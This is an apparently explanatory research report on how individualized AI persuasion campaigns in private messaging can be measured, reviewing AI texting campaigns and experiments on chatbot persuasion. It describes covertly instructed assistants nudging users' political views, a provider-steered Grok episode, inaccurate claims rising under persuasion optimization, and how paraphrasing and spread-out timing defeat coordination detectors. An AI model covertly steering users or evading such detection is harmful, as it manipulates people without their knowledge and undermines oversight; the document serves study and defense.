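# Measuring individualized AI persuasion in private channels

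## What an individualized private campaign is and what can be measured

Political campaigns in the United States have begun to use AI agents, programs built on large language models, to hold text-message conversations with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. A little over 10,000 people wrote back, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), and a chatbot built with the startup Convos answered them. A Republican strategist told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that in almost all such campaigns a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the recipient engages. CBS News'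 *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that by late October a growing number of midterm campaigns were trying agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

The public knows the Wisconsin figures because Defend Our Courts gave them to a reporter, and it knows the wording of one message because somebody shared it. Companies that sell the service told Javaid that their clients would rather not go public. If Defend Our Courts had also kept quiet, outsiders would have had almost nothing to count.

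### Three conditions

An individualized private campaign has a coordinated purpose, gives each recipient different wording or a different conversation, and leaves no public trace. A public trace is a post, advertisement or other record that an outsider can find without help from a participant or service provider.

Requiring a coordinated purpose rules out most persuasion in private messages, such as a cousin arguing about the election in the family chat. It also rules out a chatbot that picked up an unintended political lean in training, although such a lean might matter a good deal.

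Tailoring separates these campaigns from bulk messaging. *Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024) reports that a WhatsApp user can send one text to a broadcast list of up to 256 contacts. Anyone who has two of the copies can see that they match. The AI texting campaigns combine bulk and individualized messaging. An opening text sent unchanged to a million phones is bulk messaging, and the campaign becomes individualized only when someone replies.

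Most of the influence operations that researchers have studied left a public trace. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its 2016 operation on Twitter, so researchers could later work out that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content (cited in Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*). Outsiders could not compute the equivalent figure for a text-message campaign.

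### Hard cases

The Wisconsin texts included a statement that they came from "a virtual assistant", and some states require such a disclosure. A campaign with a disclosed chatbot still counts as individualized and private, because only the recipient sees the disclosure. Excluding these campaigns would also remove the ones that are easiest to document.

Whether a romance scam, in which a stranger feigns affection to get money, counts as an individualized private campaign depends on its scale. An operation that runs the same scam on thousands of people, with an AI writing to each of them, meets all three conditions, while one con artist with one victim is not a campaign. The scam counts as persuasion even though its goal is a payment rather than a vote, because persuasion covers what people do as well as what they believe. The payment also makes the effect easier to measure, since a bank transfer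 leaves a record and a changed opinion usually doesn't.

Targeted advertisements fall outside the definition if a public archive lists them. For example, when PolitiFact reported in June 2026 on AI-made political ads in Texas, it could see in the public Meta Ad Library that they had appeared on Facebook users' screens roughly 1.4 million times. But WhatsApp lets people open a chat with a business after interacting with its ad on Facebook or Instagram. The archive includes the ad but not the conversation that follows, which can be part of an individualized private campaign.

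Covert agents in a public forum don't count as an individualized private campaign either, however well they tailor their replies. Linvill and Warren (2024) uncovered a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that answered real users' posts about US elections, and counted more than 130,000 posts. They could do this because the posts were public, as were those of the covert AI accounts that researchers ran on Reddit.

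An assistant whose provider steers its answers is harder to classify. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of HBO. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, and it brought up the same subject. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbot output normally varies and these replies made nearly identical points.

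All of those replies came from one instruction, so they were coordinated in a sense. The episode fails the other two conditions because the replies were nearly identical and appeared publicly on X, where people noticed them the same day. A more careful provider could avoid both problems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that steering can be less blatant than Grok's, and they built a subtle version for a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Some participants got an assistant instructed to argue against their own view of universal basic income, at most once per session and only where the conversation offered a natural opening. A company that did this in a commercial app would be running an individualized private campaign, and it would need no accounts to send messages from because users would come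 to the assistant themselves.

After the Grok episode, xAI promised to publish the bot's system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. Outsiders could then check those instructions, but the prompts would not show whether a provider had steered its model through training.

### Persuasion, manipulation and secrecy

The definition covers both honest and dishonest messages. Persuasion is influence through communication on what someone believes, prefers or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the two in much the same way and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, only for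 giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

Persuasion is easier to measure when the term covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. An observer can often establish that people changed their minds without being able to tell which sentence persuaded them, and real conversations mix the two. For example, a canvassing bot can cite a real court ruling and exaggerate its consequences in the same text. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice.

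Counting the manipulative passages in intercepted messages can show how the sender behaved, but it gives little evidence of how much harm the messages did. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

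A campaign is covert if it hides from the recipient who is speaking or why, and private if it is hidden from everyone else. The Wisconsin chatbot was private but not covert, at least about being a machine. Linvill and Warren's network was covert but entirely public. Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant was both covert and private, which is the worst combination for an observer because outsiders can't see the messages and recipients have no particular reason to report them.

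### Who can see what

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. According to Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues, WhatsApp encrypts everything except its broadcast channels this way by default, Viber encrypts individual and group chats, and Telegram encrypts only one-to-one "secret chats". Ordinary text messages lack this protection, and *Communicating With Others*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that eavesdroppers could read them.

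Encryption hides the text of a message, but EFF stresses that it does not hide the metadata, which includes who wrote to whom, when and from where. The Freedom of the Press Foundation adds the size of the message and the approximate location of both devices, and notes that a company that owns a messaging app can see any of this data it retains. Signal is the exception among the large apps, since Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues list it as encrypting metadata too.

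What the platform sees also depends on how the campaign connects to it. WhatsApp states that it cannot see personal messages, one-to-one or in groups, so a campaign that poses as 500 ordinary people would leave Meta no copy of its messages. But if a business lets Meta's AI help with its replies, Meta receives the chats, and WhatsApp does not count them as end-to-end encrypted, according to its *About end-to-end encryption*. Meta can also keep messages sent through the Cloud API, a connection for business software, for up to 30 days, according to its *Data Privacy & Security*.

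An AI developer can see a campaign's messages despite end-to-end encryption if the model runs on the developer's servers. The campaign's software is one of the two "ends", so it holds the readable text and passes it to the model to get a reply. The developer can log this exchange, but usually doesn't know who the recipient is or whether the reply reached them. If the campaign runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer sees nothing.

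| Who | Text of the messages | Metadata | View across recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Own conversation | Own conversation | None |
| Platform or phone carrier, no end-to-end encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform with end-to-end encryption | No, apart from some business chats | Usually | Through metadata |
| AI developer, model on its own servers | Yes | Little | Within the campaign's use of the model |
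| AI developer, downloaded model | No | No | None |
| Outside researcher | Only what one of the others hands over | Only what one of the others hands over | Depends on who shares |

### An invented campaign and five quantities

An invented example makes it easier to compare ways of observing such campaigns. Suppose a messaging app has 5 million users and someone runs 500 AI accounts on it. The accounts write to 50,000 users, and 1,000 of those hold a sustained conversation. The opening message makes a short argument, so everyone contacted counts as exposed. The campaign then reaches one percent of the app's users, and one in every 5,000 users on the app has a sustained conversation with it. On average, each account writes to 100 people and has sustained conversations with two of them.

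"Measuring" this campaign could mean finding out any of five things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another.

The most basic thing to measure is whether a coordinated campaign is happening at all. Establishing this takes several messages that someone can link to each other, or an admission such as the one in Wisconsin.

Exposure is the number of people who received the persuasive content, here 50,000. Knowing that a campaign exists isn't enough to estimate this number, since five recipients who come forward might be five out of fifty or fifty thousand. Even the sender may find that the number of people contacted differs from the number exposed. Velez and colleagues controlled their assistant completely, but over eight weeks only 60 percent of the people assigned to the persuasive version had a conversation in which basic income came up.

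Tailoring varies in degree. At the low end, a program can turn one script into 50,000 different wordings without knowing anything about the recipients. At the high end, each conversation builds on what the person has said about their job, their rent or their fears. A search for duplicate messages would miss both, but only the second fits the argument to the person. To tell them apart, researchers need several recipients' messages and some knowledge of who those recipients are.

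A campaign's effect is the difference between what people think or do after exposure and what they would have thought or done without it. Researchers cannot measure this from the messages alone. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen points out that a persuasive argument in a model's output may or may not work, depending on the user, their prior views and the context in which they read it. Estimating the effect therefore requires a comparison with similar people whom the campaign did not reach.

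Opinion polls are no substitute, because the example campaign would shift support far too little for any poll to detect. Even if every one of the 1,000 long conversations ended in a changed vote, support among the app's users would move by only 0.02 percentage points. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual messages look organic and that coordinated influence shows only in the aggregate, which may hold for a group discussion full of agents. In the paper's simulations, 80 added agents raised the share of participants against capitalism by 33.2 percent.

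The last quantity is responsibility. Different parties may have registered the accounts, sold the software, paid for the campaign and made the model, and responsibility can stay uncertain even when everything else is known. In the Grok case, the public could read the replies, but xAI did not explain who had caused them until nearly two days after the change. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

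### Why methods for public campaigns lose their signal

Schroeder and colleagues explain that researchers usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as identical text, identical links, or posts made within minutes of each other. Language models make it easy to remove that similarity. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this weakens detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, planted AI-written campaigns in part of the data, and scored each detector by how reliably it ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

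The detector for identical text scored perfectly on copy-and-paste campaigns but fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel posted its own paraphrase. The detector for synchronized posting dropped from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. Matching shared links worked only when the channels shared links. A detector that compared meaning instead of wording found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when the channels posted vague claims once a day, at most one of the ten channels it rated most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

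Those campaigns were synthetic, and real operators may be clumsier, or may use older accounts that blend in better. Still, the detectors were given every message, and for the example campaign they would have none. Share counts would not help either, because people are unlikely to share a reply about one person's rent, and the advertisement archives would have no record of the campaign because nobody bought an ad. None of these tools can run until a recipient, the platform, the AI developer or the campaign itself hands over some of the messages.

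## How far a conversation with an AI changes minds

Most of what researchers know about how persuasive AI conversations are comes from experiments in which they run the AI themselves and randomly assign who talks to it. Random assignment gives them a comparison group, which an observer of a real campaign lacks.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the design on an unusually large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each participant either to chat with a model instructed to argue for one side or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect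 is the difference in points between the two groups' average final ratings. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Persuasion studies use a control group because belief ratings change even when nobody argues. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points. It also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, probably because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The AI's arguments therefore account for about 13 of the 14.6 points.

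Many people move a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so an effect of 13 points does not mean that 13 percent of people changed sides. In the same experiment, 23.1 percent of those who began on the believing side ended on the disbelieving side, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, applied the design to elections, assigning voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that preferences shifted several times as much as they do after a typical political ad. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models against standard campaign advertisements in two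 survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven and xAI's Grok the least.

Unlike the targets of a covert campaign, Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The evidence on whether knowing this weakens persuasion is mixed. When Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI wanted to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the announcement. But their experiment was only large enough to detect a reduction in the persuasive effect of roughly half or more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings cut persuasive effects by 48 percent across two experiments with 3,208 people. If warnings work that well,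 experiments that disclose their purpose may underestimate how much a covert campaign could persuade people with the same conversation.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied features of the AI, which let them estimate how much each one contributes to persuasion. The table gives the main results from the *Science* study in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change to the AI | Effect without the change | Gain |
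|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 (predicted) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Reward model that picks replies, on Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.50 |

Post-training is the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, and the gap between them in persuasiveness was larger than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

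One form of post-training aimed directly at persuasion used a reward model, which the researchers trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small, freely downloadable Llama model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own machines, where no AI developer could monitor it.

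The researchers also compared eight prompts, including ones that told the model to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, was 27 percent more persuasive than simply asking it to be as persuasive as it could. The prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing (a technique built on listening and sharing experiences) were less persuasive than the simple request. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

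An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all the AI models' claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimate that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

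The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it made a slightly higher share of inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a co-author of both the *Science* study and the voter study, guesses that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

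AI models can persuade people even when the position they argue for is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. They found that the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Models instructed to give only accurate information were much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. But whoever runs a covert campaign writes the instructions and can choose a model that does not refuse.

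### Against expert persuaders

Before the newest models, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. In a post, Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found the two about equally persuasive on average, with wide variation by model, topic and format. Tadepalli adds that in the newest studies, which put the most advanced models into live conversation, AI is more persuasive than people.

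In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, none of whom knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the top performers of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

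Compared with a neutral chat, the crowd workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

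That lead disappeared in a separate condition where the AI had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With them, the AI's estimated advantage over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied.

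The speed limit matters for private campaigns because an account that poses as an ordinary person wouldn't be credible if it answered with 294 words in under a second. Staying credible would reduce its effect by about four points. It would then be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but could hold a thousand such conversations at once. A chatbot that is identified as a machine can reply at full length, if the recipient is willing to read that much on a phone.

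Researchers don't yet know how much short messages weaken the effect. In one version of their conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible. The conversations shrank from 1,226 words to 588 and contained about a third fewer claims, but the effect did not detectably weaken. However, the test could have missed a loss of four points, and it did not slow the AI down.

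Two further experiments compared the AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of conversations with the public. The AI shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The researchers then measured donations to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised funds for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

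### From opinions to actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote, pay or sign. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and submitted a name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second. Other researchers have studied purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, for example, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had AI agents help people choose a book.

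The versions of the AI that changed opinions of a petition the most were not the ones that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These are too few points to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

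Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A private campaign could therefore get thousands of sympathizers to act while changing hardly anyone's opinion, and a survey of opinions alone would not detect most of the campaign's effect.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants were paid to have the conversation beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to engage this much outside a survey, and leave open whether the results extend to more demanding behaviour such as vaccination.

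### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in the voter experiments, about a third of the effect remained when Lin's team contacted participants again some weeks later.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable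 effect on how much they gave.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the measurable effect of the example campaign. Suppose that each of its 1,000 sustained conversations has the full 12.9-point effect and that the opening message alone has none. The average shift among the 50,000 people contacted is then about 0.26 points, falling to about 0.04 ten months later. Researchers who learned of the campaign within a week would be looking for a small effect, and those who learned of it the following year would have almost no effect left to measure, even if the vote it concerned had taken place in between.

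### What tailoring adds

An individualized campaign gives every recipient different words. The 0.43-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personal data measures something narrower than how much those differences contribute, so it doesn't show that tailoring hardly matters.

The studies tested three ways of using participants' personal data. Some models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it in the prompt. Others were trained on conversations labelled with participants' opinions, age, gender, party and similar details. In the third method, a reward model used all of this information to choose among replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any study.

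The participants in the comparison group also had a live conversation, in which the model could respond to what they said. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added gain from giving the model information about people in advance. For example, if someone opposes a new tram line because construction would close the street outside her shop, the model can address that once she types it, whether or not it has her age and party.

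There are reasons to expect advance information about a person to add little to persuasion. Tailoring a message to a type of person helps only if different types respond to different messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that people mostly respond alike. Demographic data are also a poor guide to why a person holds a view, since two shopkeepers of the same age and party may oppose the tram for unrelated reasons. The written explanations did contain participants' reasons, but participants would often have raised the same points in the chat anyway.

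Knowing about the reader in advance may help more in a single message than in a conversation, where the sender can ask questions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues matched ChatGPT's messages to readers' psychological profiles. It reports that the matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones, both in how persuasive readers judged them and in how much readers were willing to pay or donate.

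It is harder to measure how much more persuasive a model becomes by answering a person's own objections. In the *Science* study, a generic 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. The models responded to what people said, but the conversations were also far longer than 200 words and had room for more facts, so the extra three points or so can't all be credited to responsiveness.

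Costello and colleagues tested tailored messages without a conversation. Participants wrote down which conspiracy theory they believed and why, and some of them then received one message that answered those reasons. It reduced belief by about 10 points relative to the control group, which was 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The untailored messages in the *Science* study achieved only about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. This difference may not be due to tailoring, because the two studies differed in topic, country and model, and two-thirds falls within the plausible range for the tailored message.

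In a cleaner test, researchers would write a reply to each participant's objection, then give half the participants the reply to their own objection and the other half a reply meant for someone else, matched for length and number of claims. Neither study did this. A reply's relevance could add a fraction of a point or several points to its effect, and the small result for personal data does little to narrow that range.

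Responding to someone changes their belief much less without evidence. In another version of the conspiracy experiment, the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. It could still respond to the participant and try to build rapport, and it told more stories. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. If answering objections works, it is probably because it helps the model choose facts relevant to the person's reasons for their belief.

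A campaign of this kind doesn't need data on its targets in advance, because it can send everyone the same opening message and learn what it needs from their replies. An investigator who finds that the campaign bought no voter data or personality profiles therefore can't rule out close tailoring, since the evidence of it would be in the conversations.

### Repeated conversations

Most of these experiments measure the effect of one conversation, but a campaign or a commercial assistant can talk to the same person every day. Akbulut and colleagues studied repeated use by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them. The chatbot gave personal advice and had no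 political position to argue for, so the results are more relevant to trust and openness than to persuasion.

Repeated use affected people more than personalization did. Over time, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and were more willing to take its advice. Personalization did not make them feel closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. On the first day, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to follow its advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it appears to have too much information about them too soon. But the chatbot with memory had no stored information on the first day, and people reacted to it in nearly the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions to personalize may explain the difference.

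The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster from day to day with the chatbot that had memory than with the one that had no information about them, although people's own accounts of how much they had shared showed no such difference. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot with memory to collect more and more material for its next argument without the other person noticing.

Hackenburg and colleagues' debater experiments leave for future research whether repeated political conversations add up to a larger or longer-lasting change. Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of stealth persuasion had little effect, but a single open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations in a survey experiment they ran for comparison.

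## How often persuasive conversations happen outside experiments

Researchers pay the participants in most persuasion experiments to have the conversation. A campaign has to find people who will have it without pay, so its total effect depends on how many people it contacts, what share of them engage, and how much the conversation changes those who do. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that most studies look only at how persuasive a message is per person, although its impact also depends on how many people it reaches.

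In the example campaign, 2 percent of the people contacted, or 1,000 people, hold a sustained conversation. If each conversation raises the person's chance of supporting the campaign's side by 10 percentage points, about 100 people change sides. That is one in 50,000 of the app's 5 million users.

A ten-point effect is plausible for a conversation in an experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. With those effects, the example campaign would persuade about 130 people at first, and about 50 would still be persuaded after a month.

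Multiplying a response rate from a real campaign by an effect from an experiment is risky, though, because the people who respond to a campaign may differ from those in the experiment. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take surveys, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Facebook and Instagram ads. Velez and colleagues suspect that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are the most politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. But people who answer a campaign's text could be easier to persuade, if they are mostly undecided voters with a question.

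### How many people reply

The AI texting campaigns of 2026 provide some figures for the share who engage.

| Campaign or vendor | Contacted | Replied | Stayed in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | Just over 10,000 (0.9%) | Not reported |
| A midterm campaign | Not reported | 1.7% | 10–20% of those who replied, for an hour or more |
| Vector Political, partner's estimate | Not reported | 5–10% | 10–20% of those who replied, for ten or more texts |
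| Vector Political, partner's totals | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations (about 1%) | Not reported |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio, and Tadepalli takes the 1.7 percent from CBS News' report on the midterms. The last two rows come from one interview in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* with Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns.

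Santalucia's estimate is five to ten times what his totals imply. The estimate and the totals could both be right if the 2.5 million texts include several to the same person, or if the firm counts an exchange as a conversation only after more than one reply. Nobody outside the firm can check this without knowing how many different people it texted. All of these numbers come from campaigns and vendors, and vendors have an interest in reporting high ones.

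The example campaign is doing well by this evidence. At the midterm campaign's rates, 850 of its 50,000 targets would reply and between 85 and 170 would stay for an hour, of whom only 9 to 17 would change sides. An hour is a strict standard, since the average conversation in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes, but an hour of texting can include long gaps.

Accounts that hide their purpose might get more replies than these campaigns did, because the people who receive political texts are already tired of them. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes gets five a day and that they make her "super, super annoyed." A message that seems to come from a neighbour doesn't have that problem. Once the conversation has begun, though, posing as a person may not help any further. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI.

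### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimated their combined cost per vote. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, then ran a second set offering $1 for a conversation. They also priced the same conversation on Prolific and compared all three methods with an unskippable YouTube video ad.

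| Way of reaching people | Cost of one conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, from 130 million adults |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, from 110,000 users |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000, from 42 million viewers |

Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went to getting people to talk. Even with a dollar on offer, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad (0.9 percent) wrote the chatbot at least two messages, which is about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin.

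The comparison with YouTube depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain in the real world, where people don't pay close attention. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used 1 percent for the video ad but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14 percent, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot conversations.

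They chose these assumptions to favour the chatbot and described the exercise as setting bounds. The result therefore suggests that chatbots were at most about twice as cost-effective as video ads. Simon cites the published version of the estimate, $48 to $75, as a sign that AI persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory. This interpretation holds only if the chatbot works as well on strangers as on paid participants.

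The models have improved since. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier experiments. More persuasive models lower the cost per vote, but they don't make people more likely to click on the ad.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A company that steers its own assistant spends much less to get people's attention. Velez and colleagues imitated this case in a field experiment. Their assistant had web search, voice input and image generation, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

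Participants first used the assistant for four weeks, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
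- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI inside a survey.

All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The model had a hidden instruction to wait for a conversation about something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against universal basic income (UBI). The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday questions about money give the model many chances to mention it. They also thought AI companies might have a reason to promote it.

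The assistant had fewer chances to bring up universal basic income (UBI) than the researchers expected. They had assumed that nearly everyone in the stealth group would encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the app's daily digest and a set of suggested questions about the economy for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60 percent of the stealth group. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

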